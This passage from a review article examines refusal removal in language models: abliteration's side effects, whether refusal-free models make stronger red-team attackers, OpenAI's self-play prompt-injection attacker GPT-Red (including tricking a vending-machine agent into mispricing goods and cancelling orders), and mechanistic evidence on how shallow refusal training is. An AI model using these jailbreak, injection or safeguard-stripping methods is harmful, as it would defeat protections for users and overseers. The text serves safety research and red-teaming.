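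The original models never refused, yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Neither version of either model had any skill at the task. The market's rise over the period can't explain the difference, because both versions of each model saw the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The abliterated versions also used fewer words of doubt when they criticised their own predictions.

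On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. Fafuła emphasizes that the two models moved in opposite directions, but Gemma's average change was close to zero.

It is less certain that removing refusals caused the optimism. One developer made both abliterated models by a procedure that isn't fully public, and Fafuła had no control model with an equally large edit in a random direction. The evidence also comes from one task in one language. Fafuła found that the download for the edited Gemma included an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. A tester who compares an original model with a downloaded refusal-removed one may mistake a formatting fault like this for an effect of removing refusals.

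The optimism might also be a general tendency to agree, a possibility that Fafuła raises. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found such a tendency in one of two abliterated models. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested whether an "uncensored" model is free of political bias about Taiwan. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements, and the score for a pair was

score = P(yes to the Republic of China (Taiwan) position) − P(yes to the People's Republic of China position)

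A score of +1 means full agreement with Taiwan's side, and −1 means full agreement with Beijing's. Subtracting one probability from the other cancels out any tendency the model has to say yes to everything.

Abliteration raised the average score of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on sovereignty by no more than 0.06, because the edited model affirmed claims from both sides more often. It became more likely, when asked in traditional Chinese characters, to affirm both that Taiwan is a country (from 22% to 51%) and that it is part of the People's Republic (from 42% to 60%). The choice of characters affected the score far more than the edit did. The original model scored +0.58 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and +0.05 in the simplified ones used in mainland China, and the edit hardly changed this gap.

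Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed more. Before abliteration, it refused in 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and afterward it refused in none. Its average scores on sovereignty rose by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the script or language. Yet it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of at least 77%, and sometimes used Beijing's official terms for the events of 1989 as its own. This is unsurprising, because abliteration adds no information and there is no particular reason for it to change a view the model already states freely.

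The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on which side's answers count as correct, a political question in which Ko has a stake. A bigger limitation is that both pairs of models were heavily compressed to run on a home computer. Ko also found that a four-sentence instruction stating Taiwan's position raised the edited Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. Because the instruction supplied the answers to many of the questions, these scores measure how readily the model follows instructions rather than what it would say without them.

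## Does removing refusals make a better red-teamer?

When a tester removes an attacker's refusals, the model attempts more requests, but its attempts may get worse if the change has damaged it. With a again as the share of requests that the attacker really attempts and s as the success rate of those attempts, a modified model that attempts everything beats the original if

s (modified) > a × s (original)

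In tests by Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B completed at most 21% of its attacks, so a modified version that never refused would succeed more often overall even if its success rate per attempt fell by three quarters. But a model that already attempts 95% of requests would succeed less often overall if removing its refusals lowered its success rate per attempt by a tenth.

The benefit of removing refusals depends heavily on how often the model refused in the first place, which varies with the task and its wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 conversations in a cyber defence competition. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of prompts with the same meaning that lacked such terms. A red-teamer's instructions usually state a harmful goal outright, so a model in that role will probably refuse more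 often than the models in the competition did.

### Twenty-two attackers without refusals

Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to stop refusing. They then used these models to attack 29 targets, including closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers had about 25 tries at each of the first 50 requests in *HarmBench*.

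The study used four attack methods. In PAIR, the attacker rewrites its prompt over several rounds in response to the target's replies. TAP works similarly but branches into several versions each round and keeps only the most promising. PAP rephrases the request using various persuasion techniques, without feedback. Crescendo gradually leads up to the request over a conversation. For each pair of models, Panfilov and colleagues used the success rate of the best method. TAP was the strongest overall, though PAP and Crescendo did better against well-defended targets.

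Average success rates were higher for more capable attackers, rising almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The rank correlation was above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker. However, four early Llama models resisted attack far better than expected from their scores, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training.

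The drop in success against the most capable targets may be somewhat exaggerated. Those targets were closed models, which cost money to query, so Panfilov and colleagues never ran PAP or Crescendo against them and ran TAP only with the strongest attackers. The best result from one or two methods will tend to be lower than the best from four. The link between an attacker's ability and its success is less affected by this problem, and it also appeared on a second set of 50 requests chosen to be unambiguously harmful. Every attacker did better on that set than on *HarmBench*.

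Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and an understanding of people. That is plausible, but all the correlations were high, because capable models do well on nearly everything. The models also had to answer the test questions without writing out any reasoning, which is a bigger handicap in physics than in philosophy, so the science scores may be a poorer measure of the models' ability.

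### Predicting success from the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts attack success from the difference in ability between attacker and target. They put both ability and success on a logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. It stretches differences near the top of the scale: going from 0.89 to 0.99 on MMLU-Pro counts for more than four times as much as going from 0.20 to 0.30. The capability gap and the predicted success rate are then

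gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how quickly success changes with the gap, and the intercept b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues used a median line across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, to forecast how attackers would do against future models.

The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62. Against a target with the same score, the gap is zero, so the logit of the success rate is −0.79 and the predicted rate is about 31%. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap in logits is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90. The logit of the success rate is then 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 = −2.34, and the predicted rate is about 9%.

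The intercept behind these predictions looks too low. Panfilov and colleagues also list separate fits for 27 targets, and 19 of those fits have a positive intercept. Without the four early Llama models, which were also left out of the forecast, the median slope is 1.45 and the median intercept is 1.23. With these values, the same attacker would succeed 77% of the time against an equally capable target and 48% of the time against the target at 0.80. Both versions predict a steep decline, but neither is a reliable guide to the actual success rate.

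The separate fits also differ widely at the same capability gap. For an attacker as capable as its target, they predict a success rate of under 2% against Llama 2 7B and 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. The capability gap is therefore much more useful for predicting how a given target would fare against a stronger attacker than for comparing two targets whose developers trained them differently.

For someone deciding whether to modify an attacker, the curve gives a rough price for lost ability. The largest fall in MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning was three points. If the attacker at 0.62 fell to 0.59, its predicted success against a target at 0.62 would drop from 31% to 27%. That is a small loss next to what a model like Llama-3.3-70B loses by refusing. (The estimate assumes that damage from fine-tuning has the same effect as being a slightly weaker model, which nobody has tested.)

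### What fine-tuning did to the attackers

Fine-tuning had little effect on general knowledge, and no model's overall MMLU-Pro score moved by more than four points in either direction. It did more harm to the models' ability to follow precise instructions, where scores typically fell by about six points and at most by 18. The table gives the scores of six attackers after fine-tuning, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

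| Attacker | MMLU-Pro | Psychology questions in MMLU-Pro | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.62 (−1) | 0.73 (−5) | 0.57 (−18) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 (+4) | 0.73 (−3) | 0.54 (−16) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 (−1) | 0.77 (−1) | 0.67 (0) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.56 (−1) | 0.71 (−2) | 0.51 (−15) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 (+1) | 0.62 (−4) | 0.43 (−18) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 (−1) | 0.59 (−1) | 0.42 (−8) |

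Losing some ability to follow instructions matters because an attacker has to use the format the attack software expects. When an attacker broke the format, Panfilov and colleagues counted the attempt as a failure and attributed it to the attacker's lack of ability. The fine-tuning may have caused some of that inability.

Changes in individual subjects can also cancel out in an overall score. Qwen2.5 32B gained four points overall and 18 in chemistry, but lost three in psychology and four in law. Training on harmful requests is unlikely to have taught it chemistry, so the gain probably reflects a change in how it formats or picks its answers. The larger Qwen models all lost a few points in psychology, one of the subjects whose scores correlated most strongly with attack success.

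An attacker's instructions contain the harmful request that it should get the target to carry out. A side effect of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers was that some attackers often answered this request themselves instead of attacking the target. In Kritz and colleagues' work, DeepSeek-R1 also treated the request as one it should respond to, but it refused and so did not attack. Panfilov and colleagues reduced the problem with a further round of training on ordinary instructions.

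A standard refusal test would not catch this failure, because it sends the model harmful requests directly and gives a perfect compliance score to a model that answers them all. In an attack, a model with the same habit sends the target an answer instead of trying to elicit one. Testers therefore need to try a modified model in the attacker's role before they trust it.

Small models were harder to modify than large ones. Those with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters often became incoherent or repetitive and needed several attempts with different settings. This could make the weakest attackers look even weaker, and so make the relationship between ability and success look steeper than it is.

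### No attacker that still refused

Panfilov and colleagues removed every attacker's refusals so that refusals would not distort their comparison of ability. This was sensible for their purpose, but it left them with no unmodified attackers, so the study cannot show how much removing refusals helped. A strong modified attacker might have done just as well before its refusals were removed, or even better, given the loss of instruction-following.

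To isolate the effect of removing refusals, a researcher would run each model before and after modification against the same targets, with the same number of tries, and record refusals separately from failed attacks. Testing a third version, with an equally large change unrelated to refusal, would help separate the effect of greater willingness from the effect of disturbing the model in general. Isaac and Gervais used a random direction in this way.

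The closest thing to such a comparison combines two studies. Rahman and colleagues found the original Llama-3.3-70B almost useless as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues modified the same model, and its MMLU-Pro and instruction-following scores barely changed. More capable attackers succeeded more often in their study, and this model was one of the most capable, so it was presumably among the more successful. The two studies used different attack software, goals and targets, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Still, the original made few real attacks, while the modified model attempts nearly all of them with its abilities almost intact, so it is hard to see how it could fail to be a better attacker.

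### Security work before and after

Two studies from 2026 compare models before and after refusal removal, but on security tasks, not on attacks against other models. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied defensive work on vulnerable code, with tasks ranging from judging whether code contained a flaw to writing a patch that fixed it. It compared Google's Gemma 4 31B with a publicly available refusal-removed version, and did the same on some tasks for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

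Each task had three wordings, but the code and the task itself stayed the same. One prompt used ordinary code-review language, another added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and a third used professional security terms.

Refusals had little effect on the easier tasks. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time, and neither was consistently more accurate. The refusal-removed versions of Gemma and Qwen were slightly better at finding the vulnerable line. The first line Gemma named was correct 10.1% of the time with refusals removed and 9.0% in the original. For Qwen, it was correct 7.0% of the time with refusals removed and 4.1% in the original.

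The difference was much larger when Gemma had to write patches for 59 real flaws in Java programs. With three wordings of each task, each version had 177 attempts:

| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Refusal-removed Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable patch | 53 | 120 |
| Patch could be applied to the code | 44 | 115 |
| Patched program compiled | 16 | 58 |
| Patch blocked the known exploit | 3 | 12 |
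| Program passed all tests | 2 | 6 |

Most of the gain came from producing more usable patches, which more than doubled a. The share of usable patches that passed every test, s, was 3.8% for the original model (2 of 53) and 5.0% for the refusal-removed one (6 of 120), a difference far too small to mean anything with so few successes.

The prompt's wording explains much of the gap between the two models. The original model gave 32 usable patches out of 59 with neutral wording, 13 when the prompt mentioned authorisation, and 8 when it used security terms. Telling the model that the work was permitted reduced the number of usable patches, perhaps because the mention of a security review was itself a warning sign. The refusal-removed model gave 40 usable patches with neutral wording and 80 out of 118 across the other two wordings.

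With neutral wording, the original model did slightly better on the final test. Li and colleagues also tested neutral prompts on flaws in Python and in C and C++. Across all three languages, 15 of the original model's 195 patches passed the final test, against 10 of the refusal-removed model's. This difference could easily be chance, but it fits the expectation that removing refusals won't help when the model rarely refuses, and may do slight harm.

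A red-teamer's instructions resemble the security-worded prompts more than the neutral ones, since there is no neutral way to tell an attacker that its goal is to elicit malware. The Java result is therefore encouraging for refusal removal. But Li and colleagues tested only one public refusal-removed release per model and did not control for other effects of the edit, and repairing code is quite different from persuading a resistant target.

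### Removing refusals in one field only

A tester who works only on cybersecurity doesn't need a model that also complies with requests about biological weapons. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to remove only cybersecurity refusals. They work at Cracken AI, a security company that wanted such a model for authorised attacks on computer systems. They tested 24 open-weight models from 10 organisations, with 0.6 billion to about one trillion parameters.

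Their method was ordinary directional ablation with different prompts. They compared harmful cybersecurity requests with educational or defensive ones on the same technical subjects, so that the difference would reflect offensive intent rather than the topic of hacking. Ablation with more general prompts had removed refusals in every field. Petrov's attempt to match subjects had failed on a small Qwen model, but this result is further evidence that matching can work, at least in some models.

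The best result came from Kimi K2, a model of about one trillion parameters made by the Chinese company Moonshot. On the researchers' own prompts, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused every request for explicit content, 75% of those about violence and 44% of those that violated privacy. On prompts from established public tests, its refusal rate for cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%.

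Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that the edited model complied less readily with requests that were less similar to the prompts used to find the direction. They compare this to overfitting. This is a serious limitation for a red-teamer, because an instruction to manipulate another model over ten turns may look very little like those single-question prompts. A model that refuses 7% of requests in its developer's test could refuse half of the requests it receives in use.

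The edit was not very selective in most other models either. Averaged over all 24 models, it reduced refusals on misinformation by 22.3 percentage points and on cybercrime by 15.5, although the prompts used to make it concerned only cybersecurity. Some models lost refusals in every field, while others hardly changed. Refusals fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and by 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B.

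Hadetskyi and colleagues found almost no loss of knowledge. The largest fall in MMLU was 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, and no other score moved by more than 0.6 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because an edit that barely affects a model's refusals would probably have little effect on its knowledge either. MMLU is also much less sensitive to abliteration than mathematics was in Young's tests. The study also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, the method that agreed least with human labels in *SORRY-Bench*.

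The study did not measure whether the edited models were better at attacking anything. It shows that refusals can fall while knowledge stays the same. That is a precondition for a better red-teamer, but results from the smallest model that Carleo and colleagues tested show that it does not guarantee one.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

Training a model specifically to attack can improve its skill as well as its willingness. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. The company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent main models.

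GPT-Red mostly attacks by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the target reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the target act against its user's wishes. It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several targets train against each other. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making the target leak private data, and one place where it may insert text. It can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

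The variety of targets mattered. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it had a single target, but had to look for each target's particular weakness when it had many. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker and kept the target fixed, it became good against that target but did worse against others. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier trained attackers also often transferred poorly to newer targets.

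Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which human red-teamers had written prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training, succeeded on a single attempt about as often as the human attacks did. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of test queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

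In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

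This is hard to explain with a curve based on general ability alone. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and its training mixed in ordinary tasks to preserve its other skills, so the two should score similarly on a test like MMLU-Pro. The curve would then predict similar success as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework might not apply to a model trained specifically to attack.

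Wallace and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with refusals in GPT-Red. Their smaller experiments used an internal helpful-only model as the attacker, but for GPT-Red they say only that it started from GPT-5.5. They also don't say whether the GPT-5.5 in the comparisons had its normal refusal training. If it did, some of GPT-Red's lead could come from refusing less often. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since all ten tasks had the same kind of harmful goal and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the easy ones.

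Self-play could remove refusals even if no one intends it to. An attacker that refuses submits no valid attack and gets no reward, so training favours attempts over refusals, as long as the model sometimes attempts an attack. The attacker in *ANCHOR* refused every task before its own training, which presumably gave it both willingness and skill. A developer who only wants a strong attacker doesn't need to separate the two.

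GPT-Red is less directly relevant to jailbreaking. Its training included attempts to get past refusals, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it practiced these and multi-turn attacks less than prompt injection. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps the model in-house, so outside testers can't find out how well it would jailbreak other models. Few of them could afford a training run of that size, whereas Volkov showed that removing an open-weight model's refusals can cost only a few dollars.

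## How shallow is refusal training?

Researchers often call refusal training shallow because refusals are so easy to remove, but they use the word in at least four senses. It can mean that training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, that a model represents refusal separately from harm, or that training leaves a harmful ability in place and only stops the model from using it. Training could be shallow in one sense and not in the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

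### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much a model's safety depends on the first few words of its reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training. Llama answered 68.6% of them harmfully and Gemma 85.4%. The researchers then began each reply with a short refusal phrase and let the model continue. The most effective phrase cut the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the others cut them to between 2.7% and 16.4%. In ordinary text, a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so a base model can continue one once it has the opening. Safety training could therefore make such a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

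Refusal training seems to have mainly changed how the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma begin their replies. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single three-word phrase. Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions at each token of harmful answers written by another model. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

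Refusal training can work by changing only the opening of a response, because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8, so the model gives the harmful answer 40% of the time. Training can cut this to 0.4% by lowering the first probability to 0.005 and leaving the second at 0.8. But if something gets the model past the first token, it will still finish the answer 80% of the time.

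Qi and colleagues tested how shallow refusal training is by forcing the chat version of Llama 2 to begin with part of a harmful answer. With five forced tokens, 42.1% of its replies were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% were. The model still avoided a harmful reply 43% of the time in the 40-token case, so "a few tokens deep" is a slight exaggeration. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that standard preference training still makes unsafe tokens less likely at positions 20 to 100, though a staged form of training had 2.7 times as much effect there.

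The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

This also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the largest updates came from the first few tokens of the answers. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens, full training raised the rate only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

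The two models, from 2023 and 2024, answer without first writing a chain of thought. Reasoning models do write one, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether such a model refuses depends heavily on what the chain contains. The opening words of its final answer may therefore matter much less.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing and for little else. They scored each weight by

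score = | weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight |

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, for example, scores 0.1. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers, and then removed the weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the ordinary answers.

Removing less than 3% of the weights made the smaller model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so a fall to 0.50 would erase more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. A related method, which removes low-rank parts of each weight matrix, did less damage. Changing fewer than 100 of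 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) raised compliance sharply, and one such edit raised it to 71% with accuracy still at 0.58.

The 3% excludes weights that ordinary answers also need, so it understates the share of the model that produces refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without setting any aside, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Refusing therefore relies heavily on weights that the model uses for everything else, as one might expect, since the model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Even the 3% amounts to about 200 million weights in a model with 7 billion parameters.

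Freezing these weights did little to protect a model from fine-tuning, which suggests that refusals don't depend on them alone. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised the compliance rate to 94%, and freezing the two-thirds of the weights that mattered most for safety lowered this only to 89%. (Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so these figures are probably too high.) Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safety mechanism. If so, the small number of safety-specific weights explains why a targeted edit can remove refusals, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning can.

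They also tried to find the safety mechanism by training a simple classifier on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers undid refusals less effectively than removing the selected weights. Much of the model evidently contains information about harm, including parts that do little to cause a refusal.

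### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply with a harmful request because it failed to recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but didn't refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by reading a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that chat software adds.

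Zhao and colleagues examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. Later, at the end of the full prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the first point and refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if the model had simply changed its assessment of harm between the two points.

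Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

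That last result is weaker evidence than the test with harmful requests. Refusals also often begin with "No", so adding the refusal direction might leave the answer unchanged even if the direction carried some information about harm. With harmful requests, the normal answer is "Certainly", and adding the direction should make that answer more likely if the direction represented harm. Zhao and colleagues report that it pushes the model towards "No" instead. The direction therefore seems to promote the wording of a refusal, whatever the question.

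The two directions are also far from parallel. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they were parallel and 0 if they were perpendicular, was about 0.1 in Llama 2, an angle of 84 degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for the newer GPT-OSS-20B. These low values are not strong evidence by themselves, because the researchers read the two directions at different tokens, where activations differ for many other reasons.

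Harm and refusal can have separate directions whose readings still rise and fall together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the refusal reading largely followed the harm reading, as one would expect if recognising harm normally leads to refusal and a jailbreak or an edit breaks that link.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their harmfulness signal. This helps a red-teamer, which has to recognise whether the target's reply is harmful enough to count as a success. A model with its refusals removed probably keeps much of that ability, though this work didn't test one as an attacker.

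*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that refusal directions vary less between kinds of risk than harmfulness directions do. That may be why Hadetskyi and colleagues found it hard to remove refusals for cybersecurity alone. If all kinds of harm lead to much the same refusal signal, removing that signal for one kind will tend to remove it for the others.

### An ability that stays in the model

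Refusal training might leave a harmful ability intact and only stop the model from using it. The clearest demonstration concerns a different behaviour, abusive language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that often continues a rude prompt with more abuse. Part of each layer in this model computes

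output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each vector vᵢ makes certain words more likely. The activation x determines the weight of vᵢ through a matching vector kᵢ and a function σ that is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues found vectors that made insults and obscenities more likely.

Preference training then lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the vectors that promoted abuse. Instead, it made tiny changes throughout the model that together shifted x, which made x · kᵢ smaller, so the model used these vectors less. For instance, if x · kᵢ was 2 before training and 0.2 afterwards, multiplying kᵢ by ten would bring it back to 2. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of the vectors kᵢ by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it started. The model predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

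In this case, refusal training changed weights across the whole model, yet a small edit undid it. So a behaviour can be easy to reverse even if training did not store it in a few weights.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal more directly, mostly in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They compared the weights before and after safety training:

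ΔW = W_after − W_before

ΔW, the change that safety training made to the weights, had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its outputs lay mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce, so safety training had added a new computation and left the old one in place. This would explain why removing refusals often does little other damage. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them.

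Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared base models with chat models, which differ in instruction training as well as safety training.

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, and it isn't clear that this is a fault. A model that knows how explosives work can use that knowledge to answer questions about mining or history, which developers generally want it to do. Refusal training aims to change when a model uses its knowledge, and no amount of it will remove the knowledge.

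### One direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops most refusals, which suggests a very simple mechanism. Later researchers have found many directions whose removal has this effect.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random direction and adjusted it to reduce a combined loss:

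L = λ₁ L_ablate + λ₂ L_add + λ₃ L_retain

The direction is optimised to minimise a loss with three terms. The first is low if the model answers harmful requests when the direction is removed, the second if it refuses harmless requests when the direction is added, and the third if removing the direction leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions removed refusals about as well as the usual difference in means and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, and removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7.

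They then looked for whole regions of directions that all satisfy these conditions. Such a region is a cone, made up of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the b's are perpendicular to each other. They found cones with several dimensions, so refusal cannot depend on one unique direction.

A tester usually has to remove only one direction, not every dimension of the cone. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's components along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 6. A harmful prompt has components of 4 and 4, which total 8, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves a total of 4, and the model complies. Removing the direction halfway between them brings the total to zero. Every direction in this cone controls refusal, and removing any one of them is enough to make the model comply.

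Now suppose that the model refuses when either component alone is above 3. Removing one direction leaves the other component at 4, so the model still refuses until the tester removes both. Two directions represent refusal in both cases, but later layers combine them differently, and counting the directions can't show how.

Perpendicular directions can affect each other, because removing one in an early layer changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They treated two directions as independent only if removing one didn't change the other's effect through the layers, and still found more than one independent direction.

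Piras and colleagues got more compliance by removing between two and seven directions than by removing one. The directions came from a pool of 16 and were closely related to one another, and the search tried up to 512 combinations. The result could equally well reflect several separate mechanisms or a single, fairly broad refusal signal that one direction doesn't fully cover.

The case for a shared component comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed 11 refusal directions in each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some directions came from harmful requests, and others came from requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as questions with missing information or requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was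 typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the direction's strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, and directions from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

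At the strengths in their main results, every direction Joad and colleagues added made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Almost any two directions will look alike if both make a model refuse nearly everything, so their tests at lower strengths are better evidence of whether the directions differ. In those tests, the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect a little more gradually.

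Removing directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared across a mixed set of requests.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 (range) | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.0% to 14.1% |
| One computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A single direction can therefore remove most refusals of many kinds, but only if the prompts used to find it are varied enough. This makes sense if each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that category. Suppose all these parts have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. The directions for any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the typical value Joad and colleagues found. Each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, while the average of all 11 has a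 similarity of 0.96 with it, because averaging mostly cancels out the specific parts.

The paper reports that removing the direction derived from its main safety category made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while 30% to 50% of other refusals remained. That is hard to reconcile with this table, where removing the same direction from Gemma eliminated only 1.8% of refusals in the mixed set. The two tests may have used different settings.

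Joad and colleagues also found the shared part when they broke the activations into smaller features using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. A small set of features was common to most kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one or a few kinds.

On present evidence, refusal has several dimensions, but one shared component is responsible for much of the behavior in the models studied. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial setting. By their measure, one direction accounted for about 62% of the spread in activations for unsafe inputs after safety training, compared with 12% for safe ones.

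### When a refusal becomes a deflection

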